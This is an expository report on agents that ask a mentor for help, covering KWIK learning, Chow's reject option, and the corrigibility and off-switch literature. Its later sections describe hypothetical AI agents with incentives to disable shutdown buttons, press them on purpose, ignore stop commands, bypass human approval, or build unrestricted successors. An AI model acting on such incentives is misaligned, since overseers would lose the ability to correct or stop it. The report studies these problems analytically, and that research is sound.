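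*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, and nothing in the agent's experience indicates which is which. It cannot try both, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

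Most guarantees in the field avoid this problem. Some theorists assume that the designer can reset the agent at intervals, or that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state, so an agent already in Hell has no regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. The alternative is to let the agent ask a mentor who knows how to avoid Hell.

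### Answering only when the surviving hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the strictest version of this idea, called KWIK learning. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which gives an answer for every possible input, and one of them is true. In each round, the environment presents an input, possibly the hardest one available, and the learner either answers or says "don't know". If any answer is off by more than a set margin, the whole run fails. After a "don't know", the learner observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise. The chance of a failed run and the number of "don't knows" must both stay below set limits.

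If the set is finite and there is no noise, a simple algorithm meets these conditions. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far. When an input arrives, it computes each hypothesis's prediction. If the predictions all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it outputs "don't know", observes the truth and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong.

Suppose a machine has to predict whether a parcel is too heavy for a conveyor belt. Its four hypotheses are that the belt's limit is 5, 10, 15 or 20 kg. A 12 kg parcel arrives. It is too heavy if the limit is 5 or 10 and light enough if the limit is 15 or 20, so the machine says "don't know". It then observes that the belt carries the parcel, and deletes 5 and 10. An 8 kg parcel is light enough under both remaining limits, so the machine correctly answers "light enough". A 17 kg parcel is too heavy if the limit is 15 but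 not if it is 20. The machine says "don't know" again, observes that the parcel is too heavy, and is left with 15, so it can answer for every later parcel.

That run took two "don't knows", but a less helpful sequence of parcels takes three. If the limit is 20 kg and the parcels weigh 7, 12 and 17 kg, each observation removes only one hypothesis. The machine never says "don't know" more than three times, because each one removes at least one hypothesis and the true hypothesis is never removed. In general, the maximum number of "don't knows" is one less than the number of hypotheses.

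In an example from Li and colleagues, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever a certain troublemaker is present and a certain peacemaker is absent. With ten regulars there are 90 possible troublemaker-peacemaker pairs, so the learner outputs "don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group of drinkers might need to be shown all 1,024 groups.

However, a learner that never guesses may have to answer "don't know" very many times. For example, an alarm might have 40 switches and sound only if certain ones, such as 3, 8 and 20, are all on. A learner that may guess can assume "no alarm" whenever it is unsure, and it will learn the rule after at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to answer "don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

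### How KWIK relates to the reject option

Chow's "error-free system" of 1957 had already relied on much the same agreement test as KWIK, which was introduced in 2008. In KWIK, the learner also sees the correct answer each time it declines, so its refusals become rarer.

A KWIK learner declines to answer because its remaining hypotheses disagree, which is a different kind of ambiguity from the one Chow's rule handles. Li and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the probability that a biased coin lands heads. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it outputs "don't know" for 738 tosses and gives an estimate every time after that. If the coin is fair, the estimate will be about 0.5. A classifier using Chow's rule with a low reject cost would refuse to call any toss of that coin, since heads and tails are equally likely. More data resolves the KWIK learner's uncertainty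 about which hypothesis is true, but under Chow's rule there can be good reason to reject even when every probability is known exactly.

The two theories are closer in how they penalize a refusal. KWIK has no reject cost, only a limit on "don't knows". But *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), which studies learners that incur a fixed cost when they abstain, notes that KWIK would be a special case of its framework, with an infinite cost for errors and a finite cost for abstentions, if the learner saw the correct answer in every round. The reject cost is then zero as a fraction of the error cost, so Chow's threshold rises to 1 and the machine answers only when it is certain. The paper also describes a compromise by Sayedi and colleagues (2010), who let a KWIK learner make a fixed number of mistakes.

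### When the true hypothesis is missing

KWIK's guarantee depends on the true hypothesis being in the set, an assumption known as realizability. Suppose the conveyor's real limit is 17 kg, which is not on the machine's list. When a 16 kg parcel arrives, the hypotheses disagree, so the machine says "don't know" and then observes that the belt carries the parcel. That rules out 5, 10 and 15, leaving only 20. When an 18 kg parcel arrives, the machine therefore predicts that the belt will carry it, and the belt jams. With one hypothesis left, no disagreement is possible, so the machine will never say "don't know" again. Under the KWIK protocol it receives an observation only after saying "don't know", so it will never receive one that would reveal its mistake.

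AI safety researchers had taken up KWIK by 2016. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it for a classifier that should consult its overseers when its training data do not settle a case. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs cannot tell whether a wild cat counts as a cat. The talk also named realizability as one of KWIK's main problems, since no hypothesis small enough to fit inside a machine will describe the universe. Another problem is that the method works only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

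In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct and allowed the best one to be somewhat wrong. They showed that such a learner can still support efficient reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. But learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even on simple problems.

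### Bayesian agents with a mentor

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives, instead of deleting them outright. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a KWIK learner that works this way. It starts with equal weights on a finite set of models. When it estimates that their weighted average is close enough to the truth, it uses that average to predict, and otherwise it outputs "don't know". Two later AI safety papers combined Bayesian learning with a mentor who can act in the agent's place.

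Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is about environments with traps, which are states the agent cannot leave. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if its mentor is mediocre, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The theorem covers a finite number of states and hypotheses. As in KWIK, the agent is uncertain which hypothesis is true. Consulting the mentor carries no separate penalty, but the agent gives up reward when it delegates to a mediocre one.

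Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built an agent that evaluates each plan by the worst result among its plausible models of the world, so an action with unknown effects looks bad. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, explain that this earlier agent decides when to query its mentor by drawing one of its models at random according to their current weights, a technique called Thompson sampling. The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. The agent eventually does about as well as its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter gave no rate for this.

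### Surviving every step

Updating weights over all the models of a complex environment usually takes too much computation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead measure how far a new situation is from situations where the agent has already asked for help.

Their agent takes T steps. At each step it sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through every step is then the product of the payoffs,

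μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and the agent tries to make this product as large as possible. An average would hide the danger. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of a thousand steps has an excellent average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37 per cent.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret, not just the average, and the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. The agent knows T in advance, so it can set a stricter standard when T is larger. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

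To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. For any two inputs x and x′, the assumption is that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying adds at most 0.01 to the risk. The assumption depends on how the designer measures similarity. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be the wrong scale.

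### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks a question shrinks to zero. In that worst case, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs a situation with many small, unrelated decisions. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a little, and the safe action varies between sections without any pattern. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to L/20,000 in the middle, as steeply as local generalization permits. Because the risk is zero at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section gives no information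 about the next.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and in those the agent can only guess. It chooses wrongly at about 450,000 steps, and each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

For the general proof, the number of sections must grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each section would be so narrow that the wrong action would hardly matter, and even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability about e^(−L/2), or 61 per cent when L is 1.

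The theorem holds for every algorithm, even one that knows L and all the inputs in advance. But it depends on a mentor who switches between actions in thousands of narrow bands for no apparent reason. Few human supervisors are that erratic, so the result is better read as proof that some further assumption is necessary than as a prediction of how learners will perform in practice.

### When the agent can stop asking

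The positive theorem of Plaut and colleagues adds the assumption that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The class qualifies if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It also qualifies if it has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible combination, and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. For example, rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" have a VC dimension of 1. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing distances at which the learner does not yet know whether to brake, so this class needs the condition on the inputs.

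The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class, and works as follows:

1. At a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor whatever the input, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. At other steps, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks up the action that this policy recommends.
3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor took that same action. If this is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
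4. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits the risk each time the agent does so. With the right settings, the number of these actions multiplied by the risk of each goes to zero as T grows.

The number of questions depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound over T steps is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, that is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10, so with n at 10 the agent might ask at nearly three steps out of four. The share of steps at which it asks still goes to zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large.

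The agent asks mainly when an input is novel, as in distance rejection, except that it measures the distance to inputs where the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. It may still ask after seeing many similar inputs if the mentor took a different action in all of them.

Plaut and colleagues do not use a reject cost. Their 2025 paper mentions that one could combine regret and the number of questions into a single objective, "but it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff parameter." That parameter would be a reject cost, which is as hard to choose here as in selective classification. Franc and colleagues proved that setting a limit and setting a reject cost lead to the same optimal rule, but their proof does not cover an agent that is still learning, whose early questions reduce its later need to ask.

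### From avoiding catastrophe to doing the job

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. The 2024 model also assumes that the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, whatever the agent does. Plaut and colleagues later extended the result to environments where each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent, and the agent also has to earn reward. They measure regret by comparing the agent on its own path with the mentor on the mentor's path, so if the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step.

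Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. The algorithm never receives the payoffs, so its guarantee of avoiding catastrophe holds for any definition of catastrophe consistent with local generalization, including one chosen afterwards to represent a drift into worse states. An agent with this guarantee must therefore stay close to the mentor in both respects. They showed that the total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. Because the regret for avoiding catastrophe shrinks as T grows, the average regret per step goes to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also goes to zero.

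They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It relies on exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one. It must also be given the class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is KWIK's realizability assumption applied to a person's behaviour. This assumption is weaker than requiring a correct model of the whole environment, but it would still fail if a conveyor operator followed a rule the designer never thought of.

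### An agent with much to lose

Ebtekar and Cohen returned to the Bayesian approach in April 2026 with a simpler pessimistic agent. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it does nothing unusual. A new scheme can add little to its reward and, as far as the agent knows, might bring −L.

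A safety trigger hands control to a mentor when the agent's predicted value, a weighted average of its future rewards, falls to −1 or below. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, so that it can learn from what the mentors do. The probability of this at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

The safety trigger resembles Chow's rule. Let q be the agent's probability that rewards will be −L from now on, and suppose they would otherwise be perfect. The agent hands over to the mentor when the predicted value, 1 − (L + 1)q, falls to −1, which happens when q reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, this threshold is a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster. L therefore acts like the penalty for an error in Chow's rule. Unlike Chow's rule, the trigger has no penalty for using the mentor's time, and the agent's estimate of disaster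 comes from novelty rather than from an overlap between known classes.

Ebtekar and Cohen define a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest computer program that could read the agent's history and stop at exactly that moment. "Stop when the reactor first passes 500 degrees" is a short program, so that moment is highly novel. Stopping at a particular step of an uneventful run generally takes a longer program, because the program has to specify the step number. The agent's prior covers every computable model of the world and gives simpler models more weight. Some simple models predict disaster from the moment the reactor first passes 500 degrees, and past experience cannot refute them because the reactor has never been that hot before.

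By the safety theorem, the agent will never be the first to cause an event while acting on its own if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the number of bits in the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the L required, so guarding against a catastrophe that takes 100 more bits to describe needs an L about 10³⁰ times as large. The proved upper limit on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so broad protection could require a great many handovers. But for a fixed L, this limit does not grow with time, and the agent still learns to match its best mentor at almost all steps.

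The agent is not computable, so any practical version would be an approximation. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it may never attempt something that none of its mentors could achieve.

### How good the mentor has to be

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor who gets through each step safely with a probability of 0.9999 has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better not to build the system.

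In one respect, Ebtekar and Cohen's mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who watches an agent and blocks its bad actions, because the mentor has to know one safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one. But their agent treats whatever a mentor has done as precedent. It becomes less reluctant to cause an event each time that event occurs, so a mentor who causes an accident makes the agent less reluctant to cause another.

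The mentor's availability is a separate problem. Answering 100,000 questions at a minute each would take about ten months of full-time work, much of it early on, when nearly everything is unfamiliar to the agent. The theorems limit how the total number of questions grows over the long run, not how many arrive in an hour. The agent also has to wait for each answer before it acts. Waiting is reasonable when a surgeon is supervising a machine in the same room, but less so when a car encounters something strange at 100 km/h.

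Plaut and co-authors' theorems also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so its answers don't get worse as the agent asks more questions. Learning to defer, by contrast, allows for an expert whose accuracy varies from case to case. An agent that combined the two approaches would ask when a situation was unfamiliar, but only if the mentor was likely to know better.

Finally, the mentor may have to take over in a situation the agent created. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the past actions of the other policies, and that whether mentors can remain safe in those conditions is an open question. A driver who has never skidded may not know what to do when handed a car that is already skidding. The agent might also have built a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

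### Abstaining with nobody to ask

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each a human supervisor may become impractical. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore studied an agent without a mentor. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and at each step it either commits (follows that policy) or abstains (does nothing). Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs give similar rewards, and an input is stranger the farther it is from a central, familiar one.

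Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent learns nothing when it abstains, so it has to take some risks to learn. Liaw and Plaut proved that it must still be selective. If very strange inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is extremely strange, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because no input is safe to experiment on.

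Their algorithm tests for novelty by drawing a boundary around the familiar input and always abstaining outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and commits in each one until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm on average. Inside the boundary, the agent compares the expected reward of acting with the reward of abstaining, as Chow's machine does, but it has to estimate the expected reward and commits when in doubt. When the agent abstains, the objective counts the reward it could have earned by committing as a loss.

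If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps, about 14 for a million steps and 28 for a trillion. The radius does not change with experience, so the agent keeps declining inputs beyond the boundary even when committing there would have been harmless.

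## The mathematics of deference: corrigibility and the off-switch game beside Chow's rule

### The shutdown problem

An agent with a mentor chooses when to ask for help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers the opposite situation, in which people want to stop a machine that has not asked them anything. An agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, can usually score higher if it keeps running. By default, it therefore has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off or changing its utility function.

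Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction without resistance or manipulation. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and when it rewrites itself or builds other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. Soares and colleagues did not think that penalties for bad behaviour would be enough, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers has a reason to search for methods the penalties do not cover.

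Their shutdown problem is a small model of this. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
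2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or provoke someone into pressing it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button, and disabling it costs 1. If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent expects 6 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If the reward is 20, it expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it can get the programmers to press it. If the reward is 10, it expects 10 whether or not they press the button, so it has no reason to interfere.

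The right reward changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down on command and will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems. If the agent is writing software for construction machinery, it will not give up even a little utility to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because that would matter only after a press. And if it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it has an incentive to build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The agent counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and with the arm in place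 those are all heads, so its expected utility rises from 5 to 10.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. They also doubted that making an agent uncertain about its utility function would help. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and has an incentive to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

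### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied uncertainty about the utility function as a possible solution. In their off-switch game, a robot considers a single action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to choose between those two outcomes. The robot and the human always receive the same payoff.

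Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected payoff from waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with negative values replaced by zero, which cannot be lower than E[U] or 0. For example, if U is equally likely to be 6 or −2, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so Δ is 1. Theorem 1 states that when the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good.

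The analogy with the value of information holds because the robot learns from the human's response whether U is positive or negative. The argument fails if the response does not depend on U. For example, if lightning might trip the switch, a robot that waits will act or be off with fixed probabilities, which is never better on average than choosing the better of the two. The shutdown problem treats a button press much like lightning, as an event from which the agent learns nothing about what people value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see their result for a random switch as analogous to utility indifference.

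### From the off-switch game to Chow's rule

Theorem 1 includes no penalty for using the human's time. If we add one, the game becomes a reject-option problem. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose the action gains g with probability p and loses L otherwise, and asking a human who always judges correctly costs c.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if the action is bad |
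|---|---|---|
| Act | g | −L |
| Ask | g − c | −c |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is worth pg − c. Asking is therefore better than acting when (1 − p)L > c, or

p < 1 − c/L.

This is Chow's rule with a reject cost of d = c/L. Asking is better than switching off when pg > c, that is, when p > c/g.

This lower threshold also has a counterpart in Chow's theory. If "good" and "bad" are two classes, acting means answering "good" and switching off means answering "bad". A wrong "good" loses L, and a wrong "bad" forgoes a gain of g. Chow's 1957 paper allowed a different weight for each kind of error, and those weights give both thresholds. If g and L are both 1, asking can be worthwhile only when c is below one half, which is Chow's limit for two classes.

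Suppose g is 1, L is 9, p is 0.95 and c is 0.2. Acting is worth 0.50 and asking 0.75, so the robot should ask, as it should for any p between 0.2 and about 0.978. If c falls to zero, the thresholds move to 0 and 1, and the robot should ask unless it is certain, as in Theorem 1. For an action with two possible values, Theorem 1 is therefore Chow's rule with a reject cost of zero. If U can take many values, asking is better than acting when the expected loss from letting bad actions through exceeds c. This is the more general form of Chow's rule that Franc and colleagues proved optimal, with a threshold on expected loss instead of probability.

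So the likeness between the two theories is mathematical, at least for one action, one round and a human who is always right. They also share a weakness, because both depend on a calibrated p. Suppose the robot believes that p is 0.99 when it is really 0.8. It calculates 0.90 for acting and 0.79 for asking, so it acts. But acting is really worth −1.0, and asking 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give designers a similar warning, that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They found that the loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

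### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human approves 20 per cent of bad actions. If she approves 90 per cent of good ones, asking is worth 0.565 in the same example, which is still better than acting. If she approves only 80 per cent of good ones, asking is worth 0.47 and the robot should act. The change comes at about 83 per cent. More generally, let a be the share of good actions she approves and b the share of bad ones. Asking is better than acting when

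(1 − p)(1 − b)L > p(1 − a)g + c.

The left side is the expected harm she prevents. The right side is the expected benefit she blocks by mistake, plus the cost of asking her.

Learning to defer makes the same comparison. If g and L are both 1, and q is the probability that the human decides correctly, the condition reduces to the same rule, p < q − c. Models that learn to defer estimate q from examples of the expert's decisions, whereas the robot in the off-switch game starts with a model of the human.

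Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' fallible human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. She lets an action proceed with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how irrational she is. When β is 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot should defer to her if its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It should wait when

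|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ and β both equal to 1, the robot defers when its estimate of the action's value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If further learning halves σ, the range shrinks to −0.125 to 0.125. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

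### What the derivation leaves out

One could object that the derivation works only because the off-switch game omits what made corrigibility a separate problem. The game has a single move for bypassing the human, which covers both acting without asking and disabling the switch. Rabinow's character reader acts without asking every time it recognises a digit, but nobody would call it incorrigible, because an operator can still unplug it. Chow's rule takes the reject channel for granted. The reader cannot disconnect the operator's typewriter by outputting a digit, and its score does not depend on whether the typewriter remains available.

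Under Chow's rule, a machine hands over a case when it is in doubt. But people may need a shutdown button most when the machine is confident and they think it is wrong. A robot that puts p at 0.99 in the example above will not ask, however mistaken it is. It is progress when a digit reader improves and rejects fewer digits, but when a robot becomes surer of what people want and defers to them less, they lose a safeguard and may have no way to tell whether its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

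Uncertainty is also only one proposed way to achieve corrigibility. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) lists three others: utility indifference, agents that are unaware of human oversight, and agents that turn themselves off if they cause any damage. Unlike a reject option, none of these depends on a confidence threshold.

A shutdown button helps little if the damage happens before anyone presses it. People cannot follow everything a fast agent does, but an agent that proposes a risky step and waits gives them time to stop it. Later models have kept this option from the off-switch game. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses whether to "play" (act autonomously) or "ask", and a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case with one round, a human who always oversees,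 and oversight that can only permit the action or shut the AI down. In the newer game, the AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, so it need not be uncertain about what the human wants.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) goes further towards a reject option with a penalty, because it penalises both asking and overseeing. In its version of the off-switch game, the AI knows whether a proposal is of a risky kind, and the human has private information of her own. If the AI asks only about risky proposals, she can infer the risk from being asked. If it asks about everything, she learns nothing from being asked, and she either lets every proposal through or shuts down good ones along with bad ones. Asking too often therefore makes her decisions worse as well as taking up her time.

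Chow's rule describes one part of corrigibility, the decision to hand a choice to a person. It does not cover the requirements that an agent accept interruptions it did not ask for and not interfere with its off switch.

### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that a robot's uncertainty about human values may fail to make it obey when people most need it to. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. The robot's incentive to obey depends on a correct model of what the human might value, but an off switch is supposed to work even if the designers made a mistake.

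In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because even the lower figure is better than 1. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected total is negative. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down.

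Carey considered several repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the expected total to 0.9, but if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the command is unavailable, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes correctly programmed robots shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button has a small disadvantage, but fails if it has a small benefit.

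Another proposal had the robot follow orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. This resembles Chow's suggestion of comparing a measured error-reject curve with the calculated one. Carey pointed out that the check fails if the robot cannot distinguish between two actions whose difference matters to the human. For example, if it treats shutting down and carrying on as the same action, its predictions will look perfect even as it ignores every command to stop.

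Carey recommended a small shutdown module that would override the rest of the system even if the reward function and the probabilities were wrong. Its code would be simple enough for someone to verify. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and ensuring this was already one of the hard parts of the shutdown problem.

### More than one round

Even with a correct model, Theorem 1 depends on a single round, a rational human and free feedback. Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed each assumption in turn in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*.

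Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one harmful and one beneficial. It proposes the harmful one first, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it should obey, but with 99 rounds left, it expects a higher reward from ignoring the command, doing nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposing the other action. Freedman and Gleave's solution is to give the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she says "shut down" when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that none of its actions is better than shutting down.

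A robot that works over many rounds will also propose long plans, which people are more likely to misjudge, so the robot has more reason to overrule them. It could ask about one small step at a time, but the number of questions would grow with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Once each question carries a penalty, the best policy will usually be to ask only sometimes, as under Chow's rule. A robot that sometimes acts without asking is incorrigible by the standard of the original game, even if it would still stop when told to.

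A reader who commented on the article doubted that people can safely judge small steps, because someone asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were approving. Freedman and Gleave were somewhat reassured that the robots in their examples typically fail by pausing or waiting rather than by carrying out the rejected plan. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

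### When the robot knows something the human does not

The human in the original game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the human and the AI each have private information. In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

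| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell from the question which kind of code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the expected payoff is 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human then knows that any code she is asked about is modern. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is the best joint policy, and under it the AI runs the code without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

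If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best payoff is 1, which the AI achieves by always asking. If she sees the full number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI achieves it by running one kind of code without asking.

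If the AI could tell the human which kind of code it had whenever it asked for approval, she would approve only the two matching combinations, for a payoff of 2, and the AI could always defer. But this requires the AI to convey everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues proved that when the AI can send only limited information, adding one possible message can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does. They left open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

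The standard rule in learning to defer treats the expert's accuracy on a case as given, but in these games the human's accuracy depends partly on what she can infer from the AI's decision to ask.

### Several agents with one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues asked whether a group of agents will defer if each would defer on its own. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager makes mistakes (β = 1).

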